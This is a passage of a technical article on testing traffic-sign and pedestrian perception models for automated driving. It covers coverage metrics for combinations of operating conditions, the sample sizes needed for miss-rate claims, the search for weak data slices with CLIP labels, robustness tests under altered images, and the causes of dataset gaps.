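S runs over all choices of k dimensions, and P_S is the set of value combinations that the ODD permits for them. N(v) is the number of test images with the combination v, and w(v) is the number that the developer requires. In the simplest case, w(v) is 1 for every combination, and the metric is the share of permitted combinations that occur at least once. Otherwise, each value has a weight, and w(v) is normally the product of the weights. If fog and night both have weight 3, the test set needs nine images of foggy nights. A tenth image does not raise the score, so a surplus in one condition cannot make up for a shortage in another.

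The saving grows with the number of dimensions. Cheng and colleagues give an example with 20 dimensions of three values each, which have about 3.5 billion full combinations but only 1,710 pairs. (There are 30,780 triples. The paper prints 10,260, apparently a slip.)

In the traffic-sign example, weather forms 12 pairs with each of the three other dimensions, and those three form 9 pairs with each other in three ways, which makes 36 + 27 = 63 pairs. Every image contains six of them, and 12 well-chosen images cover them all:

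| | Day | Twilight | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | clean, far | dirty, medium | partly hidden, near |
| Light rain | dirty, near | partly hidden, far | clean, medium |
| Moderate rain | partly hidden, medium | clean, near | dirty, far |
| Fog | clean, medium | dirty, near | partly hidden, far |

Pairwise coverage is now 100%, but 96 of the 108 full combinations remain untested. One gap is a dirty sign on a foggy night. The test set has fog at night (with a partly hidden sign), a dirty sign in fog (at twilight) and a dirty sign at night (in rain), so all three pairs count as covered. A recogniser that misses every dirty sign on foggy nights would still pass all 12 tests. The 12 images contain only 48 of the 135 possible triples. Covering all triples takes at least 36 images, and 36 images would still leave 72 full combinations untested.

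Pairwise testing comes from hardware and software testing, and it finds every failure that one or two conditions cause by themselves. Relying on it assumes that failures don't require three or more conditions, which is doubtful for cameras. Darkness, fog and dirt all reduce the contrast of a sign, and a recogniser may tolerate any two of them but fail when all three occur together.

### Missing conditions

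Full coverage also does not help with a condition that is missing from the list. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, give one example with stop signs and another with railway tracks. They propose building test sets as software testers do, by looking for inputs that are likely to reveal a defect. The developer measures a property of the test data, such as k-projection coverage, adds data if the result falls short, and runs the model on the new data. If the model does worse there, the additions were useful, and the developer repeats the procedure with another property.

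For stop signs, Sahu and Carlan started from the German benchmark, on which their recogniser had a miss rate of 3.33%. Snow was missing from the conditions covered, so they added artificial snow to the images, and the miss rate rose to 32.6%. (Their text says that it "dropped" to 32.6%, but they correctly conclude that snow limits the recogniser's performance.)

They also tried adding noise calculated to make the network see a stop sign where there was none, which succeeded in 25.82% of cases. They then created images that triggered combinations of neuron activity absent from the original test set, and the recogniser missed 98.33% of the signs in them. This figure is hard to interpret because a camera may never record such images. Finally, they added a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the model's input or output can be trusted. The miss rate was 7.9% among the snowy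 images that the monitor accepted. But they do not report how many images it rejected, and a monitor that rejected nearly everything could achieve the same rate.

The railway example used RailSem19, a public set of 8,500 images taken from trains and trams. The model assigns every pixel to a class, such as rail, road or sky. It is scored by mean intersection over union, which applies the overlap measure for boxes to the pixels of each class and averages the results across classes. Sahu and Carlan trained the model on 4,200 images and tested it on 1,000. The test set contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, a pairwise coverage of 99.7%. The model scored 57.68% on this test set.

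The weather labels, however, were only sunny, rainy and cloudy. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to all the test images, the score fell to 43.87%. Random noise, which imitates a poor sensor, cut it to below 5%. Because the score is usually an average over all classes, we can't tell from the fog result how much of the track the model missed.

The coverage of 99.7% was correct for the list of labels, but the list was incomplete. The table above shows how much coverage depends on the list. Without fog as a weather value there are 54 pairs, and the nine images in the first three rows cover them all. If the developer then adds fog, coverage falls from 100% to 86%, although neither the images nor the recogniser has changed. A developer could also raise the figure by deleting a difficult condition. The developer therefore has to justify the list of conditions separately in the safety case,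 for instance with the ISO taxonomy, the ways a camera image fails, and accident reports. Even then some conditions will be missing. ISO 34503 states that no practical ODD definition covers everything that can occur where the vehicle is used.

Both studies are small, each using one model and one dataset. Because the German benchmark has few physical signs per class, the two miss rates for stop signs may come from only about ten signs. These rates are good evidence that a missing condition can matter a lot, but not a reliable estimate of how often a recogniser misses stop signs in real snow.

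### Synthetic and collected images

Sahu and Carlan's method calls for real images, but they lacked the resources to collect them and used artificial snow and fog instead. They leave open whether synthetic test data can replace collected data.

One advantage of synthetic images is that a developer can add fog to an image and leave everything else as it was, so any additional miss must come from the fog. Two recordings from the road, one clear and one foggy, usually also differ in their signs, traffic and light. Synthetic images are also cheap and keep the labels of the originals. In Cheng and colleagues' prototype for a detector of cars ahead, software works out which combination of conditions would raise coverage most, and simulators and image-generating networks then produce a matching image.

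Fog added to images by software may not match what a camera records in real fog. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones and scatters the light of headlamps, but a uniform grey veil does neither. A network may therefore fail the test because of a flaw in the image software, or pass it and then fail in real fog. The framework of the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association has an annex on validating virtual test environments, with separate requirements for how well a simulation reproduces each kind of disturbance.

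A developer can do a simpler check by comparing miss rates on synthetic and real images of a condition for which real images exist. If artificial rain on dry images produces a very different miss rate from real rain, there is little reason to trust the same software's fog. Until such a comparison succeeds, failures on synthetic images are a good reason to collect real ones, but a good result on synthetic images should not count as evidence for the real condition.

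### How many samples a condition needs

Sahu and Carlan acknowledge that a single image is enough to cover a pair, but one image provides almost no evidence of a miss rate. The number of samples a condition needs depends on what the developer wants to claim about it.

The claim that needs the fewest test images is that the miss rate is below a limit, supported by a test with no misses. If the true miss rate is p, the recogniser finds the sign in all n independent images with probability (1 − p)^n. The limit per image in Pai's runway example is 0.1. A recogniser that misses 10% or more would pass a test of 66 images with probability at most 0.9^66, or slightly less than 1 in 1,000. So 66 images without a miss support a miss rate below 0.1 at 99.9% confidence. At 95% confidence, 29 images are enough.

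However, this test also rejects most good recognisers. One with a true miss rate of 5%, half the limit, would get through 66 images without a miss only about 3% of the time, and even one with a rate of 1% would pass only about half the time. A larger test can allow some misses. With 500 images, the developer could accept up to 29 misses at the same confidence, and the recogniser with the 5% miss rate would pass about 80% of the time.

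Pai asks for much more, because the aim is to know the miss rate itself to within a small tolerance. The paper uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured average can stray from the true one:

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Here ε is the tolerance and δ is the accepted probability of exceeding it. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between the required miss rate of 0.1 and the critical miss rate of 0.124, and sets δ to 0.001. These values require 26,393 independent samples. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the tolerance, so using the whole gap would cut it to about 6,600.

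Hoeffding's inequality holds for any miss rate, including 50%, where measured rates scatter most. Pai therefore calls the resulting sample size a pessimistic worst case and mentions the normal approximation as an alternative. For a miss rate near 10%, that approximation gives about 6,800 samples at the same tolerance and confidence. All figures in the following table except Pai's were calculated for this comparison.

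| Method | Independent samples | Claim at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No miss allowed | 66 | the miss rate is below 10% |
| 29 misses allowed | 500 | the miss rate is below 10% |
| Normal approximation | about 6,800 | the measured rate is within 1.2 percentage points of the true one, if that is near 10% |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 26,393 | the same, for any true rate |

For a safety case, the first two rows are usually enough because the claim only concerns an upper limit. Greater precision is worthwhile if the recogniser's true miss rate is close to the limit, or if the developer wants to add up the contributions of several conditions.

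All these numbers are counts of independent samples, and video frames of the same sign are not independent. In the runway example, 66 images come from about six signs. In the extreme case, where the network detects a sign in all its images or none, the developer has only six samples. If the network misses none of the six signs, the developer can only claim with 99.9% confidence that the miss rate is below 68%.

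The cautious rule is to count each physical sign once per condition, for example by choosing one frame at random from each distance band. Even different signs are not fully independent if the car passed them on the same drive, through the same fog and with the same dirt on the lens. Sixty-six signs from one foggy night are good evidence about that night, but to support a claim about fog in general, they should come from many drives and places. Counted this way, the 421 test signs of the German benchmark would supply at most six conditions with 66 signs each.

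### Choosing what to test

The developer now has to multiply the number of samples by the number of combinations. The following table shows the smallest possible total in each case for the four dimensions with 108 combinations. For example, to give every pair enough samples, the developer fills each of the 12 cells in the pairwise design.

| Every one of these has enough samples | Cells to fill | 66 per cell | 500 per cell | 26,393 per cell |
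|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 4 | 264 | 2,000 | 105,572 |
| Pairs | 12 | 792 | 6,000 | 316,716 |
| Triples | 36 | 2,376 | 18,000 | 950,148 |
| Full combinations | 108 | 7,128 | 54,000 | 2,850,444 |

Distance is easier to cover than the other dimensions because a car approaching a sign passes through all three distance bands. One approach can therefore supply a sample for each band, and 2,376 approaches would be enough for the 7,128 samples in the bottom row. Different weather and dirt conditions need separate approaches, so the developer has to wait for fog and then find dirty signs while it lasts.

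Testing many cells also makes it more likely that some will pass by luck. If a recogniser had a miss rate of exactly 10% in all 108 combinations, about five of them would pass by luck at 95% confidence with 29 samples each. At 99.9% confidence, the chance that even one would pass is about one in ten, which is a good reason to prefer the stricter level. A good recogniser also becomes more likely to fail. Even one that misses only 1 sign in 10,000 has only about an even chance of getting through all 7,128 samples without a miss. A developer who tests many cells therefore has to allow some misses and set the permitted number beforehand. Adding images to a failed cell until it passes would invalidate the stated confidence.

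Few projects can fill every cell, so engineers have to choose which ones to fill. They can start by deleting combinations that cannot occur, as Cheng and colleagues' formula allows. Some combinations that can occur are still hardly worth recording. Sahu and Carlan note that a coverage tool may suggest a sunny scene with snow and a rainbow, and that engineers should filter such suggestions by likelihood and difficulty of recording.

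Such a filter is usually based on exposure, which is how often a vehicle encounters a condition. De Gelder and colleagues describe two ways to express exposure. ISO 26262 uses classes that differ by about a factor of ten, while data-driven methods estimate the expected number of encounters per hour from recorded driving. There is rarely enough data to estimate exposure to combinations of many conditions, so researchers often treat the conditions as independent, which can cause large errors. For example, if 5% of driving is in fog and 20% is at night, independence would put foggy nights at 1% of driving, but fog often forms at night, so the true share may be much higher.

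Exposure should not be the only criterion, because a rare condition can cause most of the failures, as fog did in the runway calculation. The developer also needs a rough estimate of the miss rate in each condition, which synthetic images or a small first sample can provide. Physical causes help the developer choose which triples to cover. Fog, dirt and distance all reduce the sign's contrast or detail, so their combinations should have their own images. Country and rain affect the image in unrelated ways, so pairwise coverage is probably enough for them.

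A reasonable plan for the speed-limit recogniser would be to collect at least 66 signs for every pair, add the triples that share a physical cause, and collect 500 or more signs wherever the first results come close to the limit. The weights in k-projection coverage can express the minimum. If every value has weight 9, each pair needs 81 images, and the metric stays below 100% until every pair has them. The developer should include only one image per sign, because the formula counts images and 81 frames of the same sign would also meet the requirement.

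Such a test set contains far more fog and dirt than normal driving does, so its overall miss rate is not the miss rate in normal driving. To estimate the latter, the developer has to weight the miss rate for each combination by that combination's exposure. People or a labelling model must also label each image for every dimension, because an image taken at night without a light label does not count towards night.

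Some cells will stay empty. If the developer cannot find 66 dirty signs on foggy nights, the ODD can exclude fog at night while permitting it by day, because ISO 34503 allows conditions to depend on each other. But the vehicle must then recognise fog at night and switch the function off, and the developer has to test that too. The standard calls for tests at the boundary of the ODD and outside it, so foggy nights remain in the test plan even after the ODD excludes them.

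## Finding the conditions in which errors concentrate

Once the test images have condition labels, the developer can look for weak slices, on which the model's error rate is clearly higher than on the whole test set. One way is to run an ordinary test and sort the errors by condition. The other is to vary one condition, such as fog density, while keeping everything else the same, and measure how the model's performance changes.

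### Sorting errors by a single condition

The simplest analysis is a table with one row per condition. Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, give one for a traffic-sign system from the chip company Qualcomm. The system combines a camera with lidar and missed 0.49% of the annotated signs in 221,068 driving sequences. This is part of their breakdown:

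| Condition | Sequences | Missed signs |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 145,412 | 0.67% |
| Dusk or dawn | 12,395 | 0.36% |
| Night | 63,641 | 0.17% |
| Urban | 95,806 | 0.32% |
| Rural | 69,443 | 0.66% |
| Highway | 55,819 | 1.16% |
| Clear weather | 176,238 | 0.52% |
| Heavy rain | 1,271 | 0.44% |
| Fog | 1,629 | 0.72% |
| Hail | 1 | 0.00% |

The system misses fewer signs at night than during the day. The lidar may be the reason, since it works without daylight and gets strong reflections from the coating on traffic signs. A camera-only system may show the opposite pattern. *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained only on daytime images of Indian signs did much worse in real night scenes until the researchers added night images to the training data. Developers therefore cannot rely on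 a list of weak conditions found for another model.

The rows for very rare conditions are of little use. The system missed no signs in hail, but the data contain only one sequence with hail.

A table of single conditions can also mislead because conditions occur together. If more of the daytime sequences come from highways, that could explain part of the higher miss rate by day, but not all of it. If the miss rate depended only on the type of road, it would be 0.32% at night even if all the night sequences came from cities, and the actual rate is 0.17%. The table still doesn't show whether highways are difficult in general or only in certain light. The developer needs miss rates for combinations of conditions to find out, and there are usually too many combinations to check by hand.

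### Searching combinations of conditions

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that automates the search for conditions in which errors concentrate. The algorithm takes the test images, the model's errors and a list of ODD dimensions with their values, and produces a ranked list of weak slices.

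It first has to label the images, because most image collections lack condition labels and labelling by hand is expensive. For this it uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP compares an image with several short descriptions and picks the closest one. A developer could give it the image of a sign together with the descriptions "a clean traffic sign" and "a dirty traffic sign", without first training it to recognise dirt. (Gannamaneni and colleagues applied it to faces and pedestrians, so the sign examples here are only illustrations.)

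The result is a table with one row for each object, one column for each dimension and a final column for the model's errors. A search method called SliceLine then looks for weak slices in this table. It starts with single values, such as "night", and continues with pairs, such as "night, dirty sign". It could go on to larger combinations, but Gannamaneni and colleagues stop at pairs. Each slice S of the test set D receives a score:

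$$\text{score}(S)=\alpha\,\frac{e_S-e_D}{e_D}-(1-\alpha)\,\frac{|D|-|S|}{|S|}$$

Here e_S and e_D are the error rates on the slice and on the whole test set, and |S| and |D| are the numbers of objects in them. The first term increases with the slice's error rate, and the second penalizes small slices. Gannamaneni and colleagues set the weight α to 0.95. In most of their experiments, they also ignore slices with an error rate below 1.5 times the average.

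The penalty greatly lowers the scores of rare conditions. The invented recogniser in the first section missed 30% of signs on rainy nights and 4.8% overall, and a tenth of the signs came from rainy nights. Rainy nights therefore score 0.95 × 5.25 − 0.05 × 9, or about 4.5. If only 1% of the signs came from rainy nights and both miss rates were unchanged, the score would be almost zero. This ranking suits a developer who wants to improve the overall error rate. But in a safety case, a rare condition can matter more than a common one, as fog did in the runway example. In that case, the developer should raise α or examine the small slices separately.

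### Correcting for wrong labels

CLIP makes mistakes, and they tend to make a weak slice look better than it is. Suppose the recogniser misses 20% of the signs that CLIP labels as dirty and 5% of the signs that it labels as clean. Somebody checks a sample by hand and finds that 80% of the "dirty" labels and 95% of the "clean" labels are correct. These shares are the precisions of the two labels. Both observed miss rates are then mixtures of the true miss rate on dirty signs, x, and the true miss rate on clean signs, y:

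$$0.20 = 0.80\,x + 0.20\,y, \qquad 0.05 = 0.05\,x + 0.95\,y$$

Solving the two equations gives x = 0.24 and y = 0.04, so the recogniser really misses 24% of dirty signs. The general formula is

$$p(e\mid S)=\frac{p(e\mid C)\,p_{\neg C}-p(e\mid \neg C)\,(1-p_C)}{p_C+p_{\neg C}-1}=\frac{0.20\times0.95-0.05\times0.20}{0.80+0.95-1}=\frac{0.18}{0.75}=0.24$$

S stands for the objects that really have the property and C for those with the label. The formula uses the error rates for objects with and without the label, p(e|C) and p(e|¬C), and the precisions of the labels C and ¬C, p_C and p_¬C.

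The denominator measures label quality. The observed difference between the two error rates equals the true difference multiplied by the denominator, so in the example a true difference of 20 percentage points shrinks to 15. If both precisions were 50%, the denominator would be zero. The two observed rates would be equal whatever the true rates were, and no formula could recover the true rates from them. The algorithm therefore discards slices with a denominator close to zero.

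The formula also assumes that the recogniser's errors do not depend on whether CLIP labelled the sign correctly. This can easily be false. Suppose the recogniser misses 50% of signs in deep shadow and 5% of other signs, whether or not they are dirty. If CLIP mistakes shadow for dirt, and the 20% of "dirty" labels that are wrong all belong to clean signs in deep shadow, the observed miss rate for that label is 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 50% = 14%. The formula converts this into a miss rate of 16% for dirty signs, when the true rate is 5%.

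Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the assumption does not always hold. Their full equation has two more terms for cases where it fails, but estimating them takes a lot of manual labelling, so the algorithm omits them. It needs only the precisions, which they estimate from 60 hand-checked samples per label.

### Tests with known weak slices

Gannamaneni and colleagues first tested the search on an artificial table of 200,000 rows in which they had planted weak slices. The table had nine dimensions with two values each, which gives 162 slices defined by one or two values. About 30 of these were weak. When the labels had a precision above 80%, the search found nearly all of the weak slices, with or without the correction. At precisions of 10% to 40%, it found only a few without the correction and most of them with it, but the correction also led to more false alarms.

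The second test used CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities that already has reliable labels. A general image classifier had to recognise that each photograph showed a person, and it failed on 5.6% of them. It often failed on people in hats, apparently because it classified the hat instead of the person. All of the seven top-ranked slices involved hats. Four of them were:

| People wearing a hat who are also | Error rate with CLIP's labels | After correction | True error rate |
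|---|---|---|---|
| without a beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| young | 34% | 54% | 50% |

Using CLIP's labels alone underestimated the error rate in all seven slices, by 9 to 31 percentage points. The corrected estimates were too high for six of them, by 4 to 18 points. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating an error is the safer mistake. That is reasonable for a search if somebody checks the results, but the corrected figures are too inaccurate to serve as miss rates in a safety case.

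### Weak slices in road and rail models

Gannamaneni and colleagues then examined how well three models find pedestrians. Two of the models are public, and an industrial partner supplied the third, which is for trains. CLIP labelled each pedestrian by age, gender, skin colour, clothing and blur. For each model, this was the worst of the five top-ranked slices (the average error rates follow from the published differences):

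| Test images | Average error rate | Worst slice | Pedestrians in it | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k (road) | 5.7% | partly hidden, image not blurry | 319 | 22% |
| Cityscapes (road) | 1.5% | adult, dark skin | 690 | 10% |
| RailSem19 (rail) | 64% | young, dark skin | 173 | 100% |

These results are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. All five top slices for BDD100k include "not blurry", which would mean that the detector does worse on sharp images. But only 48% of CLIP's "not blurry" labels and 71% of its "blurry" labels were correct. The published figures imply that, before correction for these labelling errors, the detector missed about 7% of the pedestrians labelled as sharp and 5% of those labelled as blurry. With around 2,200 pedestrians in total, this gap could be due to chance. The correction divided it by only 0.19, making it about five times larger,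 and since both precisions come from small samples, the right factor could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 10. The finding about partly hidden pedestrians is more credible because those labels came with the dataset.

In Cityscapes, the top five slices all include the label "dark skin". The observed error rates were about 4% with this label and 1% without it, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. However, only 55% of the "dark skin" labels were correct. If CLIP tends to apply this label to people in shadow, and the model also tends to miss people in shadow, the formula will count the effect of shadow as an effect of skin colour. A real difference would be serious for both safety and fairness, so someone should repeat the analysis with hand-checked labels.

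The rail model's 100% error rate appears to be capped, because the published difference puts the slice 46 percentage points above the 64% average, which would be 110%. This impossible result indicates that the correction was too large, probably because only 42% of the "young" labels were correct.

Two further restrictions matter for traffic signs. Gannamaneni and colleagues removed small pedestrians, partly because CLIP cannot label them reliably and partly because size would otherwise dominate the ranking. A sign recogniser has to read signs while they are still small, so its developer would need another way to label small signs. The search also covers only missed objects. If a recogniser reads a speed limit off an advertisement, there is no real sign to describe as dirty or distant, so a useful list of dimensions would have to cover almost everything else at the roadside.

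### Groups of similar images without a name

Like a coverage metric, the algorithm cannot reveal a condition that is missing from its list, such as low sun. Other methods need no list and group images by their embeddings, the series of numbers that a network computes from each image. Similar images usually have similar embeddings.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a slice by a function that takes an image and its correct label and returns 1 if the image belongs to the slice and 0 otherwise, so a slice need not correspond to a named condition. Domino groups images by their CLIP embeddings and the tested model's errors, then generates a description of each group. Spotlight, also from 2022, uses the tested model's own embeddings and gives no descriptions. A third method, SVM-FD, uses CLIP and describes the slice it finds.

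Gannamaneni and colleagues ran all three on the celebrity photographs. The top slice of each method looked like this:

| Method | Images | Error rate | Share of all the classifier's errors | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 11,726 | 62% | 64% | several, including "a photo of the vocalist person" |
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 92% | 33% | none |
| SVM-FD | 2,642 | 43% | 24% | "a photo of a person wearing a hat" |

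Domino put almost two thirds of all errors into one slice, and its descriptions of that slice do not explain the errors. SVM-FD identified the hats but not the combinations that made their effect worse. Spotlight's slice has a higher error rate than any slice in the previous table, so it may reflect a real weakness that the nine listed attributes miss. But Spotlight uses the errors to form its groups, so the high error rate partly results from the method.

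Gannamaneni and colleagues also found that these slices overlap little with the weakest slices defined by the listed attributes. This comparison favours their method, because a method that discovers a weakness outside the list will also score badly. Their stronger objection is that, in practice, the developer cannot collect more images like those in a slice, or exclude the condition from the ODD, if nobody can say what the images have in common.

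A developer can still use such groups to extend the list of dimensions. If an engineer notices that the sun is low in many of a group's images, the developer can add "low sun" to the list, label all images for it and repeat the search.

### Changing conditions on purpose

Sorting errors shows only where they occur. To isolate their cause, a tester has to alter the same image or simulated scene, as with the artificial fog described earlier.

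In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) tested traffic sign classifiers on altered images, in work by the German Federal Office for Information Security. They trained two classifiers on the German traffic sign benchmark, with accuracies of 99.0% and 97.4% on the unaltered test images. Their robustness score is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every change in a given range. A score of 86.5% for rotations of up to 15 degrees would mean that for 13.5% of the images, at least one angle in this range leads to an error. The score therefore measures the worst case, and the error rate at a typical angle can be much lower.

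Both classifiers scored at least 93.9% for random noise, rotation and uniform changes in brightness. They did much worse when some parts of the image became brighter and others darker, as happens with reflections, and their scores for stickers on the sign were very low. Higher accuracy did not always bring higher robustness. When the tester could change all pixels slightly and independently, about half the images were robust for the less accurate classifier and almost none for the more accurate one. (Such changes are more typical of a deliberate attack than of weather.)

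The most useful result is that combining two changes to an image causes errors that neither change causes alone. Shifting the image gave a score of 94.7%, resizing it gave 93.0%, and doing both gave 85.5%. Separately, the two changes cause errors on at most 5.3% + 7.0% = 12.3% of the images, but together they cause errors on 14.5%. At least 2.2% of the images therefore cause errors only when both changes are applied, and a tester who varies one condition at a time would miss them. Both networks are old, and Berghoff and colleagues expected carmakers' models to be more robust, so the individual scores are mainly of historical interest.

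In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested combinations of conditions from the start. In the CARLA driving simulator, a car approaches a stop sign at 48 km/h while five public object detectors process its camera images. They varied cloud, rain, fog, and the direction and height of the sun, with three levels each, and tested every combination of these with four degrees of occlusion, for a total of 3⁵ × 4 = 972 runs. Another 1,056 runs used more extreme weather, more kinds of obstacle, and signs with graffiti or altered colours.

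The pass criterion depends on the stopping distance d, which they calculate from the speed v in km/h, the reaction time t in seconds and the friction f between tyre and road:

$$d=\frac{v\,t}{3.6}+\frac{v^2}{250\,f}$$

For a dry road this is about 26 metres. By that point, the average confidence of the five detectors must reach 0.75 and stay at or above that value.

Among the weather settings, fog and the height of the sun had the largest effect. Partial occlusion also greatly reduced confidence, even in clear weather. When a parked ambulance hid part of the sign, average confidence was close to zero at 26 metres and passed 0.75 only within about 13.5 metres. By the same formula, a car could stop in that distance only if it were travelling at about 31 km/h or less.

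Vassilev and colleagues present three more runs with the ambulance, in rain at night, in rain by day, and in a mixture of cloud, rain and fog at night. The detectors reached 0.75 at 11 to 12.5 metres in these runs. The ambulance therefore caused most of the delay, and bad weather added only a metre or two. This comparison is possible because the simulator repeats the same approach in different weather.

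Altered signs made the model's confidence unstable. In clear weather, it was about 0.65 at 43 metres, fell to 0.15 at 32 metres, rose to 0.40 at the stopping distance and became reliably high only at about 8 metres. A test at a single distance could have missed this.

The results do not translate directly into miss rates, because an average confidence of 0.40 can mean that two of the five detectors are certain and three detect nothing. A car using one of the first two would stop. The criterion is also too lenient for rain, because the study applied the dry-road stopping distance to all runs, while the formula gives 51 metres on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.25. CARLA also simplifies the weather and produces no motion blur.

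Vassilev and colleagues therefore added two drives with a real car, in which a person stood in front of the stop sign. At 40 km/h, the average confidence was still about zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres. All five detectors missed the sign, so their disagreement, which the study uses to measure sensitivity, gave no warning. At 16 km/h, the confidence dropped from about 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 metres and recovered just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. The drives show that such failures also happen outside the simulator, but two drives are too few to estimate how often.

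Controlled tests can miss conditions in which errors concentrate, because testers only vary what they think of. The number of tests also grows quickly as testers combine more conditions. Vassilev and colleagues call this a basic limitation of their design and suggest sampling combinations at random or concentrating the search on settings near known failures.

### Weak slices that appear by chance

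A developer who examines enough slices will find some that look weak by chance, even if the model has no weakness. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a statistical test that wrongly flags a normal slice 5% of the time. In eight independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%.

A search over an ODD involves far more than eight tests. Ten dimensions with three values each give 3,675 slices defined by up to three values. Suppose a recogniser has a true miss rate of 5% in every condition and each slice contains 66 signs. On average, about 60 slices will have eight or more misses, a miss rate of at least 12%. About six will have ten or more, a miss rate of at least 15%, or three times the true rate. These six would rank at the top even though the recogniser's true miss rate is the same in them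 as in every other slice.

Errors in real test data come in groups, which makes this worse. A small slice that happens to contain the over-exposed right-of-way sign from the German benchmark will look weak, regardless of the condition that defines the slice.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error probability by the number of tests. In the example, a slice would then need 14 misses among its 66 signs to count as weak. This prevents almost all false alarms but fails to detect many weak slices. A slice with a true miss rate of 15% would reach 14 misses only about 11% of the time.

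Chung and colleagues' tool, Slice Finder, uses a more flexible method called α-investing. It starts with an allowance of error probability, uses part of it on each test and regains some whenever a test finds a weak slice. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) compares several such methods and describes fixed corrections like Bonferroni as unsuitable for open-ended exploration, where nobody knows the number of tests in advance. Slice Finder also requires a minimum difference in performance, because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a very large slice.

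Gannamaneni and colleagues do not describe a correction for multiple tests or a second test on new data, so the slices they report are best treated as candidates.

A test on fresh data is the most convincing way to confirm a candidate. The developer selects a few slices, sets a threshold for each and only then collects new signs. With six candidates and 66 new signs for each, a threshold of nine misses keeps the probability of any false alarm at about 3%. A slice with a true miss rate of 15% will reach this threshold 67% of the time, and one with a rate of 20% will reach it 93% of the time. The new signs must come from other places and other drives, because more images of the same signs would only repeat the original chance result.

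The developer should also estimate a confirmed slice's miss rate from the fresh data alone. The original figure was one of the highest among thousands, probably partly because of luck.

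## Tracing errors to gaps in data, model or specification

A confirmed weak slice shows where a model fails, but not why. Suppose a speed-limit recogniser misses 24% of dirty signs and 4% of clean ones. The training data may contain too few dirty signs, or the annotators may have labelled them wrongly. The network may have failed to learn from adequate data. The dirt may cover the digits, so the image no longer shows the limit. Or the missed signs may belong to a type the ODD omits, such as the electronic signs above motorways.

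The developer needs to know the cause of an error because a remedy for one cause is often useless against another. For example, ten thousand more training images will not make a covered digit visible. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about wrong outputs in general, which can look identical but need different remedies.

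### A map of the possible causes

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, draw the possible causes as a map. The whole map is the world, and the ODD is a region within it. The trained model covers most of the ODD, but not all of it, and the part it covers has holes. They use three traffic signs to explain the map:

- A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car developed for Europe.
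- A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the ODD but outside the part that the model covers. Here the data are insufficient or wrong.
- A sign can also be in the training data without the model learning it, because the developer tuned the training settings for the highest overall score. This is a hole in the model.

The third case can easily happen. If a sign type makes up 0.2% of the images, a model that never recognises that type loses at most 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

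The map relies on the boundary of the ODD, which may be wrong. The Chinese sign is rightly outside the ODD, but an electronic speed limit sign on a German motorway is also outside if nobody listed it, even though the car will pass many of them. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which nobody foresaw when many datasets were made, so a detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. The map also has no place for images that lack the necessary information.

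Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues (2025), in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, do include such images. They separate model-related gaps, where the network's design does not suit the task, from two kinds of data-related gaps. If the data cover too few situations, the uncertainty is "epistemic" and more knowledge would reduce it. If the recording is noisy or ambiguous, the uncertainty is "aleatoric" and more data of the same kind will not help. Because model-related gaps also count as epistemic, a developer who finds high epistemic uncertainty knows that an improvement is possible, but not whether to change the data or the network.

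They also separate a confirmed weakness from a lack of test data. A model is acceptable in a condition o if its performance s reaches the target τ with sufficient probability:

$$P(s \ge \tau \mid o) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Here α is the accepted probability of falling short. Suppose the target is a miss rate below 10%. Two misses in ten signs are compatible with a true miss rate from about 3% to 56%, so the developer needs more test signs before looking for a cause. Twenty misses in 100 signs put the rate between about 13% and 29%, which confirms the weakness. The paper presents a concept without experiments, so it offers no evidence of how well the method works in practice.

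Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch list fourteen "safety concerns" in four categories: the open world, the data, the network, and its evaluation. The last category is a useful addition because an apparent weakness may come from the test. The table below compares the three schemes.

| Cause | Hodge and colleagues | Moustafa and colleagues | Abrecht and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few or unsuitable training examples | in the ODD, but not covered by the model | data gap, reducible | insufficient coverage, biased data, mismatch between training data and use |
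| Wrong labels | same region ("erroneous data") | not listed separately | insufficient labelling quality |
| Model did not learn what the data contain | hole in the model | model-related gap | side effects of design choices, brittleness |
| Image lacks the information | no place on the map | data gap, irreducible | mentioned under rare cases |
| Sign or condition missing from the ODD | outside the ODD | outside the analysis | limits on how fully anyone can specify the ODD |

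The checks below are one way to diagnose a particular error, since none of the three schemes is a procedure for doing so. They start with the one that takes the least effort.

### Counting the training examples

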